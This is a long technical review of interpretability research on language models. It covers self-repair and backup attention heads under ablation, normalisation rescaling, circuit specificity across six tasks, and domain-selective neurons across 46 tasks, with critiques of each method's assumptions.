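In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would credit the head with less than half of what it adds.

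Two different mechanisms can produce these numbers. A later part may start to contribute, or it may stop subtracting.

| | Head | Later part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Suppressor, intact | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Suppressor, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is 0.2 in both cases, so the ablation does not distinguish them. With a suppressor, the head's net contribution was only 0.2 because the later part cancelled the rest, whereas with a backup, the head supplied the full 0.5 in the intact model.

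The negative name movers fit the second pattern. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces their behaviour to the name movers' output. When the researchers replaced this input to the negative heads with its value from an unrelated sentence, the heads had nothing left to suppress and attended almost equally to the two names.

### Compensation in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random activations during training and so trains a network to tolerate missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover grew with further training of GPT-2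 small on the name task.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then increased its contribution to the answer's logit, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. After ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP blocks accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was deeper, and for almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

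Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens in most of their experiments, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head.

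Some of this repair involves no change in any head or neuron. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the length of its vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, Rushing and Nanda show that for a head with no other later parts to affect

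change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and r is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation makes the problem worse. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank the divisor on every token examined, while replacing the head's output with values from other text shrank it on 91%.

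They also found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest neuron offset at least a tenth of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens, so a researcher could not prevent the repair by also ablating a fixed list of neurons.

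### Backups or standing counterweights

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. On their account, nothing switches on after an ablation. A later part's contribution always depends on the strength of the earlier signal, roughly along a straight line:

contribution = a + b × signal strength

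A strength of 1 is the normal signal, −1 is the signal from a matched input with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If b is negative, the contribution rises whenever the signal weakens. The contribution of an emergency backup would instead stay flat until the signal fell far enough, then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 candidate parts, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

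Gong and colleagues' measurements fit a gradual response better than their description of the backups as dormant. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. The eight backups together favoured the right answer even in the intact model, and favoured it more as the name movers weakened, so a negative slope does not mean that a head opposes the right answer.

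The straight line describes the response but doesn't explain how it arises. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, and suppression fell almost to zero. When the researchers instead cut only the direct connection from these heads to selected later heads, suppression weakened but the backup heads did not compensate. The backup heads must therefore respond to something that other parts of the network pass on, while the suppressing heads respond directly to the retrieval heads' output.

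If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the choice of replacement value also affects how much repair a study finds. Zero, mean and resample ablation each set the signal to a different strength, which varies between inputs and which the researcher has not chosen. In their task, the final normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This is compatible with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, who measured a share of the head's direct effect on ordinary text.

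### What single removals miss

If removing a part has no measurable effect, the model can work without it, at least on the inputs tested, but the part may still contribute when it is present. Gong and colleagues compared the loss from removing several heads at once to the sum of the losses from removing each head alone.

| Removed | Sum of single losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
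| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 heads | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group of heads appears dispensable when the other is intact. Removing both groups reduced the original logit difference by half, about twice the sum of the losses from removing each group alone. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum of the separate losses. With all eleven heads removed, the model still gave the correct name the higher logit in 71% of sentences, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the task.

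Gong and colleagues also prove that no measurement of one part at a time in the intact model can always find a backup. Let q be 1 while the main path is present and 0 after its removal, let b be 1 while the backup is present and 0 after its removal, and let

output = q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup changes nothing and its gradient is zero, as for a part with no connection to the output. When q is 0, the output depends entirely on b. Attribution patching on the intact model would miss such a backup, and so would ablating the parts one at a time.

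Real backups are not perfectly hidden, but they are hard to find this way. Gong and colleagues ablated each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. Two other scores from the intact model also did well, but both relied on prior knowledge of the name movers. One measured how closely a head's activity followed theirs (93%), and the other measured how strongly a head attended to the right name (96%). Only four of the eight heads whose effect grew most were known backups. When the researchers replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking by growth succeeded only 40% of the time on average, so the backups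 respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

The same pattern appears in small transformers trained to sort. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8%. The paper describes the combined drop as fourteen times the drop expected from the individual results, but fourteen is the ratio to the average drop from removing one component. It would be fairer to compare the combined drop with the sum of the individual drops.

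Sufficiency tests do not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without backups or negative name movers, and its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit, which missed by 0.46. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks that the two scores stay close. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the subsets that made the scores differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, which showed that the circuit was still missing some of the mechanism.

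### Remedies and their assumptions

Joint ablation works only if the researcher knows which parts to remove together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more. Searching again after the first removal takes less computation than testing every combination, and is how Wang and colleagues found the backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this check to circuits for the concept of animacy and found no strong, compact replacement, though the paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that any combination of supposedly unimportant parts should be removable without changing the output.

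Larger removals are also harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could lose any one MLP block after the first and still do the name task well, but failed after losing all of them. The blocks may compensate for one another, or the model may be too damaged to do any task. Only a comparison with other tasks could distinguish these explanations.

Removing more heads can also do less harm. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with values from sentences about unrelated people, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. Replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7. With every head replaced, the model has no information about either name and should favour neither. With only the circuit replaced, the remaining heads apparently push the model towards the wrong name. Part of the larger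 drop therefore reflects the effect of those heads rather than how much of the mechanism was removed.

Measuring direct effects avoids compensation, because nothing later in the network can respond. However, the method assumes that the part contributes directly to the answer. Duplicate token heads help the model choose "Mary" by passing a signal to other heads, so a ranking by direct effect would miss them. The direct effect also includes output that later parts cancel. In the suppressor example above, it is 0.5, although only 0.2 reaches the final score.

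Restoring one head at a time to a model reading an unrelated sentence can also miss important heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that duplicate token and previous token heads score close to zero on this measure, because they matter only when other heads are active too.

A researcher can also remove an earlier part while freezing later ones at their original values. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is direct evidence that the backups' response sustains the behaviour. But freezing eight heads chosen for being active at the same time as the name movers lowered it by 1.97, so a large loss from freezing does not by itself identify the backups. The method also assumes that values from the intact model still make sense in the damaged one.

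Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation during the ablation, so that the effect of a smaller divisor is not mistaken for repair. When Gong and colleagues froze the divisors in the name circuit, the backups' effect still grew by 81% as much as it had without freezing. Most of the backup response in this circuit is therefore real rather than a result of rescaling.

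## Six task circuits, each removed and tested on every task

The research on name completion shows which heads that task needs, but not whether other tasks need them too. Li and Subramani, who proposed the specificity gap, tested for such overlap across six tasks in five language models. They located a circuit for each task, removed each circuit in turn, and measured the damaged model's accuracy on all six tasks.

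### How they built the circuits

In three of the tasks, the model writes a short answer. For Addition, it completes prompts such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =". For Boolean Logic, it evaluates expressions such as "true and (false or true)". The third is the name task. The other three are multiple-choice, and the model answers with a letter. In CopyColors, it picks the colour of one of several objects described in the prompt. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge contain science exam questions at two levels of difficulty. The models come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

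For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 prompts and paired each with a similar one that has a different answer, such as another sum or the same options in a new order. They then estimated how much each part of the model contributes to the change in the answer, using two refinements of attribution patching. The first, EAP-IG, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts, so a part can still score highly if its gradient is near zero at one end. The second, from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues' *RelP* (2025), needs only one backward pass, during which it treats some nonlinear steps, such as the attention weights, as fixed. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large on the name task, RelP scores correlated at 0.956 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching.

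The highest-scoring 10% of parts form the circuit for one prompt. The task circuit consists of every part that appears in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits. Li and Subramani built one version from components (234 to 1,188 per model) and another from single neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They removed each task circuit by zero ablation, tested the model on 200 new prompts per task, and compared the damage with that from a matched random control.

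### Recurring parts and specific parts

Li and Subramani call a circuit consistent if most of the same parts matter from one prompt to the next. They measure this by the share of each prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. The table lists this share as recurrence. Recurrence is a median over models and tasks, and the other figures are means.

| Circuit | Recurrence | Necessity | Specificity gap |
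|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their tasks. For example, removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy on addition about as much as removing the addition circuit. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but most neurons that matter for one prompt do not matter for half of the other prompts.

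The low figures for neurons are still far above chance. If a tenth of the neurons were chosen at random for each prompt, almost none would appear in half of 1,000 prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, about 2,200 neurons, or roughly 1% of the total, do so for the average task.

Recurrence can be high before the model can do the task. Li and Subramani also followed component circuits through the training of a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, this time requiring a part to appear in 95% of prompt circuits. Recurrence was highest, between 44% and 67%, during the first 32 billion tokens. The model was still near chance on addition and the multiple-choice tests at that stage, so the recurring parts could hardly have been the mechanism for those tasks.

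### Why component circuits look alike

Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. Most of the components that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks, and in the addition circuit all 24 are. Any two selections of 24 from the same 26 blocks share at least 22, whatever the prompts or tasks. This preference for MLP blocks therefore makes the circuits consistent across prompts but keeps them from being specific to a task.

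Li and Subramani measure similarity between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of parts in both circuits ÷ number of parts in either circuit

Under EAP-IG, component circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean Logic and the name task are identical, so removing one has the same effect as removing the other. Neuron circuits for different tasks overlap by at most 0.19, except those for the two ARC tests, which overlap by 0.35 to 0.56.

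Smaller removals were also more selective. A model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at almost everything, and if accuracy is at its lowest on every task, the specificity gap has to be close to zero. Addition's circuit was specific in most of the models when the prompt circuits contained only the top 1% of components. Expanding the neuron circuits from the top 10% to the top 30% reduced their gap under EAP-IG from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

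A circuit that contains most of the MLP blocks also leaves too few for a matched control. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit under EAP-IG includes all 28 MLP blocks, so a random set drawn from the remaining components can contain only attention heads, which makes the circuit look more necessary than it is. A comparison of the two methods in Gemma 2 2B suggests that this affected the results.

| Component circuits in Gemma 2 2B | EAP-IG | RelP |
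|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks included, out of 26 | 19 to 24 | 4 to 11 |
| Necessity | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Specificity gap | 0.4 points | 13.1 points |

RelP leaves enough blocks for a proper control here, and its circuits are less necessary but more specific. The instruction-tuned version of the model shows the same pattern, with a gap of 13.7 points under RelP. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap under RelP is close to zero, so choosing fewer MLP blocks does not always make a circuit specific. But circuits with fewer blocks show a moderate gap in two of the five models, so the conclusion that component circuits are not specific is too broad.

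Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also found that MLP blocks are common to all tasks. Across ten tasks, from verb agreement to recalling capital cities, every MLP block appeared in every circuit. However, they built their circuits from the connections between components, and these overlapped much less, with a median overlap of 0.11. Excluding connections shared by all tasks lowered the median only to 0.10. Two tasks can therefore use the same blocks through different connections, and removing whole blocks cannot reveal this difference.

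### Specificity and circuit size

The Jaccard index is low when one circuit is much smaller than the other, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Under EAP-IG, the neuron circuit for ARC Challenge in Gemma 2 2B has 173 neurons and the one for CopyColors has nearly 6,900, so their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.025. On average, another task's circuit contains 63 of the 173 neurons. The neuron circuits are therefore less separate than a Jaccard index near zero suggests.

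The same sizes strengthen the evidence that the neuron circuits are task-specific. Removing those 173 neurons reduced the model's accuracy on ARC Challenge by more than half. Removing another task's circuit, which had about fifteen times as many neurons on average, reduced it by less than a third. The number of neurons removed cannot explain this difference, since removing the smaller circuit reduced accuracy more.

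### Shared and task-only parts

Li and Subramani compared the component circuits in pairs to look for task-specific parts. They divided each pair into a shared core, the parts only in the first circuit, and the parts only in the second, then removed each group separately. For this test they used only components that had appeared in every prompt's circuit.

Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except Addition. Removing the parts found only in one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. For Boolean Logic, CopyColors and the name task, removing these parts did little more harm than the control. Li and Subramani suggest that these parts may be noise from the scoring method, or may contribute to the task without being sufficient for it.

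Removing the task-only parts eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on Addition, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks. The other tasks may have had less accuracy to lose, because a model that guesses among four letters is still right a quarter of the time, while a guessed sum is almost never right. Addition is also the only task that requires the model to produce a new number, which may explain why it depends on parts that the others do not need.

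The six component circuits that EAP-IG finds in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, where heads often attend when there is nothing to retrieve. Another attends mostly to the prompt itself and favours the tokens relevant to each task: digits in addition, truth values in logic and names in the name task. This looks like a general operation for finding relevant tokens. The evidence is only suggestive, since Li and Subramani examined attention on 16 prompts per task and did not test what the head's output does. They also did not explain what the 14 MLP blocks do.

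### The name task and the limits of a fixed list

Removing the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy unchanged, even though the scoring method had ranked its neurons highly on at least half of the prompts. This may be because attention heads do much of the computation for this task, as they do in GPT-2 small, and the circuit contained only MLP neurons.

Li and Subramani found another reason when they repeated the test with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike many neurons, will have a single meaning. These features describe the residual stream, so they also capture what the attention heads add to it.

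Removing the 256 features that recurred across the name prompts left accuracy at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A list of parts that matter for most prompts can therefore miss the parts that determine the answer.

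On the other tasks, features behaved much like neurons. Their average recurrence was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from Addition, where recurrence rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. The specificity gaps were almost equal, at 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Boolean Logic and the name task had no gap with either, so the gap with neurons averaged about 45% on the other four tasks. An autoencoder with four times as many features did not raise recurrence on any of the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried it.

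The average feature circuit had 226 units, about a tenth as many as the average neuron circuit. Much of this difference comes from the selection rule. Li and Subramani chose the top 10% of all neurons, about 24,000 per prompt, but only the top 10% of the features that had any score on that prompt, between about 1,100 and 3,100. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two more directly on verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. With RelP scores, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and neuron circuits were about as small as feature circuits. This result supports using neurons, which need no second network and leave no reconstruction error.

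### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often identify different parts as important. Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' component scores on the same prompt. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits overlapped by 0.23 and their neuron circuits by 0.16. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56.

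Two lists this different cannot both be the complete set of parts that a task uses. There is some reason to prefer RelP, since Arora and colleagues found that it beat integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, in almost all of their comparisons. But better scores alone would not produce a stable circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which examined GPT-2 small on the name task and a task about comparing years, reports that a part's importance varied between prompts even when the researchers measured it by real patching. A fixed cut-off then turns small differences in score into different circuits, because a part just inside the top 10% on one prompt can fall just outside it on the next.

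The contrast between components and neurons appears under both methods, so it is more reliable than the list of parts in any one circuit. A researcher who wants to edit or remove those parts needs the list to be right, and should at least check whether a second method selects the same ones.

### Shared algorithm or shared dependency

Li and Subramani consider three explanations for the overlap between component circuits. MLP blocks may do general work that every task needs, such as turning tokens into a usable form. A single block or head may also hold several unrelated features, so that two tasks share the component but use different features within it. Or models may reuse the same operations for many purposes, in which case the overlap is a property of the model, not a failure of the method. Neurons are more task-specific than blocks and heads, which favours the second explanation for at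 least some of the overlap. The explanations are compatible, since a block could contain both general operations and features for particular tasks.

Earlier researchers had often taken shared parts as a sign of a shared algorithm. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the name task in GPT-2 Medium with a task where the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78%. The comparison covered only heads, so MLP blocks cannot account for the overlap. A published circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small had almost nothing in common with the name circuit, so not every task used these heads.

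Merullo and colleagues also tested the proposed algorithm by intervening on the model. On the colour task, the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name in the name task, were active but did not single out the wrong colours. The researchers forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The rise alone is weak evidence for the algorithm, because the intervention gave the model information about which colours were wrong. The change in the name movers is better evidence, because they attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the name circuit.

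A shared operation leads to a more specific prediction than a shared dependency, such as a block that prepares tokens for every later step. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs to say what the shared parts compute, change that computation, and check that both tasks respond as predicted. It also helps to test a task that does not need the operation. If removing a supposed copying mechanism damages two copying tasks but does not affect a task without copying, this is evidence of a shared operation. If it damages all three, the parts may be needed to process any text.

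Another way to test a circuit is to run it on a second task while replacing the activity of everything outside it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov did this in their 2024 study of GPT-2 small. The circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, did 61% as well at matching capitals to countries as that task's own circuit. The capitals circuit did only 20% as well as the category circuit at naming categories, although the overlap in components was 0.58 both ways. The category circuit was much larger, so it could contain the parts needed to match capitals to countries even if the two tasks don't share an algorithm.

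Tasks can also share only the last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes this problem for two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no". The parts they share might combine evidence or only produce the answer. In Li and Subramani's study, the three multiple-choice tests all have a letter as the answer. Under RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and the ARC tests overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, which may reflect the answer format more than the reasoning.

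Different parts of a network can carry out the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with one group of words usually worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. In six where ablation had confirmed separate mechanisms, their tests detected the difference, which makes the similarity in the copying task more credible. Low recurrence among neurons may likewise mean that many neurons can do the same job, though the paper did not cover neurons.

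### How far the results reach

Li and Subramani repeated the tests with mean ablation and got the same main result, so the choice of zero ablation does not explain it. The specificity gaps for components remained small, at 1.6 points under EAP-IG and 6.9 under RelP, while the gaps for neurons grew to 36.1 and 30.7 points. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for components and at least 0.80 for neurons.

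The tasks themselves put tighter limits on what can be concluded. On Boolean Logic, guessing gives 50%, and Gemma 2 2B scored only 51% on the test prompts, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose when its circuit was removed. On the name task, every model started at 100%, and a model can become less confident without its accuracy falling. All six tasks have very short answers, so the results may not carry over to long answers or problems with several steps. Larger models might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

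The paired prompts also determine what a circuit can contain. For the three multiple-choice tests, the partner prompt has the same question with its options in a different order. The model reads from left to right, so its activations are identical on both prompts until the first option that differs. The comparison therefore misses any retrieval of scientific facts that happens while the model reads the question. The ARC Easy circuit may mostly show how the model finds the letter that goes with an answer, rather than how it retrieves scientific facts.

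Finally, only the two ARC tests are similar in content. Addition has the clearest task-only parts, but Li and Subramani did not test subtraction or multiplication, so the 95% loss on Addition could come from damage to the model's ability to add, to do arithmetic in general, or to write any number that is not in the prompt.

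## Removing language neurons and reasoning neurons across forty-six tasks

The six-task study included only one pair of tasks with similar content, so it could show little about how much removing one task's neurons harms similar tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) located the neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks, removed each set in turn, and measured the effect on the other tasks.

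Brain-imaging research has found separate networks in the human brain for language, demanding problems such as mathematics and logic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds. This led Han and colleagues to ask whether language models have a similar division, although nobody designed them to have one.

### The tasks and their neurons

The tasks fall into four domains, one for each brain network. Eight language tasks test grammar, word forms and word categories, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine physical tasks include judging whether an object floats or sinks, and nine social tasks include judging how someone feels after losing a competition. Researchers have not tested people on many of these exact tasks in a brain scanner, so Han and colleagues treat the assignment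 of tasks to networks as a hypothesis.

Each prompt is paired with a slightly different one that has a different answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters. A task counted for a model only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60% of the pairs, where chance is 25%. This left 35 to 46 tasks per model. Han and colleagues then used plain attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer. They kept the top 0.1% for each task, which came to 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

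The sets for two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, and the sets for tasks in different domains averaged 3.0%. For sets of equal size, this means sharing about 23% and 6% of their neurons, compared with about 0.1% for two random sets. So even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different located neurons, but tasks in different domains still share far more than would be expected by chance.

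When a clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups matched the domains well, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most of the domains' neurons lie in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons also appear in the early ones.

### Losses within and across domains

The 46 tasks give 46 × 45 = 2,070 ordered pairs of a source task and a target task. For each pair, the researchers ablated the source task's neurons and measured accuracy on the target task. They used counterfactual ablation, which means that while the model read a target prompt, they set the source task's neurons to the values those neurons have on that prompt's partner. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the average losses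 for each domain in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons removed, its other tasks tested | Its neurons removed, other domains tested | Other domains' neurons removed, its tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks and the largest losses, and it accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points within a domain and 2.4 points across domains, still a ratio of about eight.

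Language is the most clearly separate domain, and it forms a double dissociation with the three kinds of reasoning taken together. The evidence for a separate domain is weakest for social reasoning. Removing other social tasks' neurons hurt performance on social tasks only about twice as much as removing neurons outside the domain, and neither of the two social contrasts in the table was significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The case for a separate set of social neurons therefore depends more on the overlaps, where the difference was significant.

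Every set in a given model has the same number of neurons, so the sets from other domains control for size. In one respect they are a stricter control than random neurons, because each set matters for some task. Han and colleagues do not report an ablation of random neurons. They also did not test any task after removing its own neurons, because they thought a loss there would be trivial, so their results do not measure how necessary those neurons are for the task.

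### Selective for a domain, not for a task

The large losses within a domain are also evidence that the located neurons are not specific to a single task. Removing the neurons located for one formal reasoning task lowered the score on another by 32 points on average. Someone who wanted to remove addition and keep the rest of arithmetic could not rely on removing these neurons, even though doing so would barely affect grammar.

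Some tasks are near-duplicates, so the averages do not show how wide each domain is. The formal reasoning tasks include addition and subtraction with two numbers and with three, each in digits and in words. Five of the eight language tasks depend on distinguishing singular from plural, so neurons that represent grammatical number could produce much of the language result without contributing to the rest of grammar. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, where neurons that help write a number could matter for any sum.

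Less similar tasks in the same domain, such as arithmetic and reading code, also shared more neurons than tasks from different domains, so near-duplicates are not the whole explanation. Averaging close pairs (such as addition and subtraction) separately from distant pairs (such as addition and syllogisms) would show how much of the damage depends on the domain and how much on the narrower type of task.

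### A misleading value or none

Counterfactual ablation is a harsh test within a domain because it can add misleading information as well as remove useful information. If a neuron helps represent the answer, its replacement value from the partner prompt is evidence for the wrong answer.

The same method can underestimate a neuron's importance when applied across domains. A neuron that represents singular and plural probably has almost the same value on "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", because the two prompts do not differ in grammar, so replacing one value with the other leaves the neuron nearly unchanged. A small drop in arithmetic performance shows that the neuron does not carry the difference between the two problems, but the model may still need the neuron for arithmetic.

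Mean and zero ablation test this directly. Han and colleagues tried both in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the loss on other tasks in the same domain, and the second is the loss on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons removed | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
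| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The effect is still selective, and the losses in other domains stay below one point. This is better evidence than the main experiment gave that reasoning tasks do not need the located language neurons. But the losses within a domain are now small too, and the model keeps almost all of its accuracy on physical and social tasks. Other neurons may carry the same information, or later parts of the network may compensate, as they do in the name circuit.

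As in the six-task study, larger removals were less selective. In the same model, counterfactual ablation of the top 0.1% of neurons lowered performance by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points across domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain loss fell from 9 to 2.6.

Han and colleagues illustrate the dissociation with a question about how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. They set the top 5% of neurons for a whole domain to zero. Without the language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors, while without the physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. The example is useful because the main tests only compare the probabilities of two answers, and a model could pass them while writing broken sentences. However, the researchers tried only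 one question on one model, and they removed fifty times as many neurons as in the main experiment.

### Is the division in the model or in the prompts?

Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people, so the overlaps might only reflect shared vocabulary. Seven of the physical tasks also use the same prompt template.

To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small. The model got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three scores are below chance because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. The ratio fell to 1.57 without the language tasks, but did not fall when any other domain was left out. GPT-2 therefore separates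 language from the other domains but shows little division among the kinds of reasoning it cannot do.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the prompts and the method would produce four domains regardless of the model. It is weaker evidence about vocabulary, because attribution patching can detect little in a model that hardly responds to the difference between two prompts. The paper also describes GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but its standardised effect sizes are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others, so the smallest gap is about a factor of two.

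In a second control, the researchers compared the prompts directly, grouping the tasks by four measures of prompt similarity. The best measure, from a network that represents whole sentences, recovered the domains with an agreement of 0.39, half the figure for neuron overlap. With all four measures, two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than expected from their wording. This extra effect was much smaller with the sentence measure (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47), so similarity in meaning probably accounts for part of the pattern. Neither control was applied to the ablations, and the second doesn't compare the kinds of answer the prompts require.

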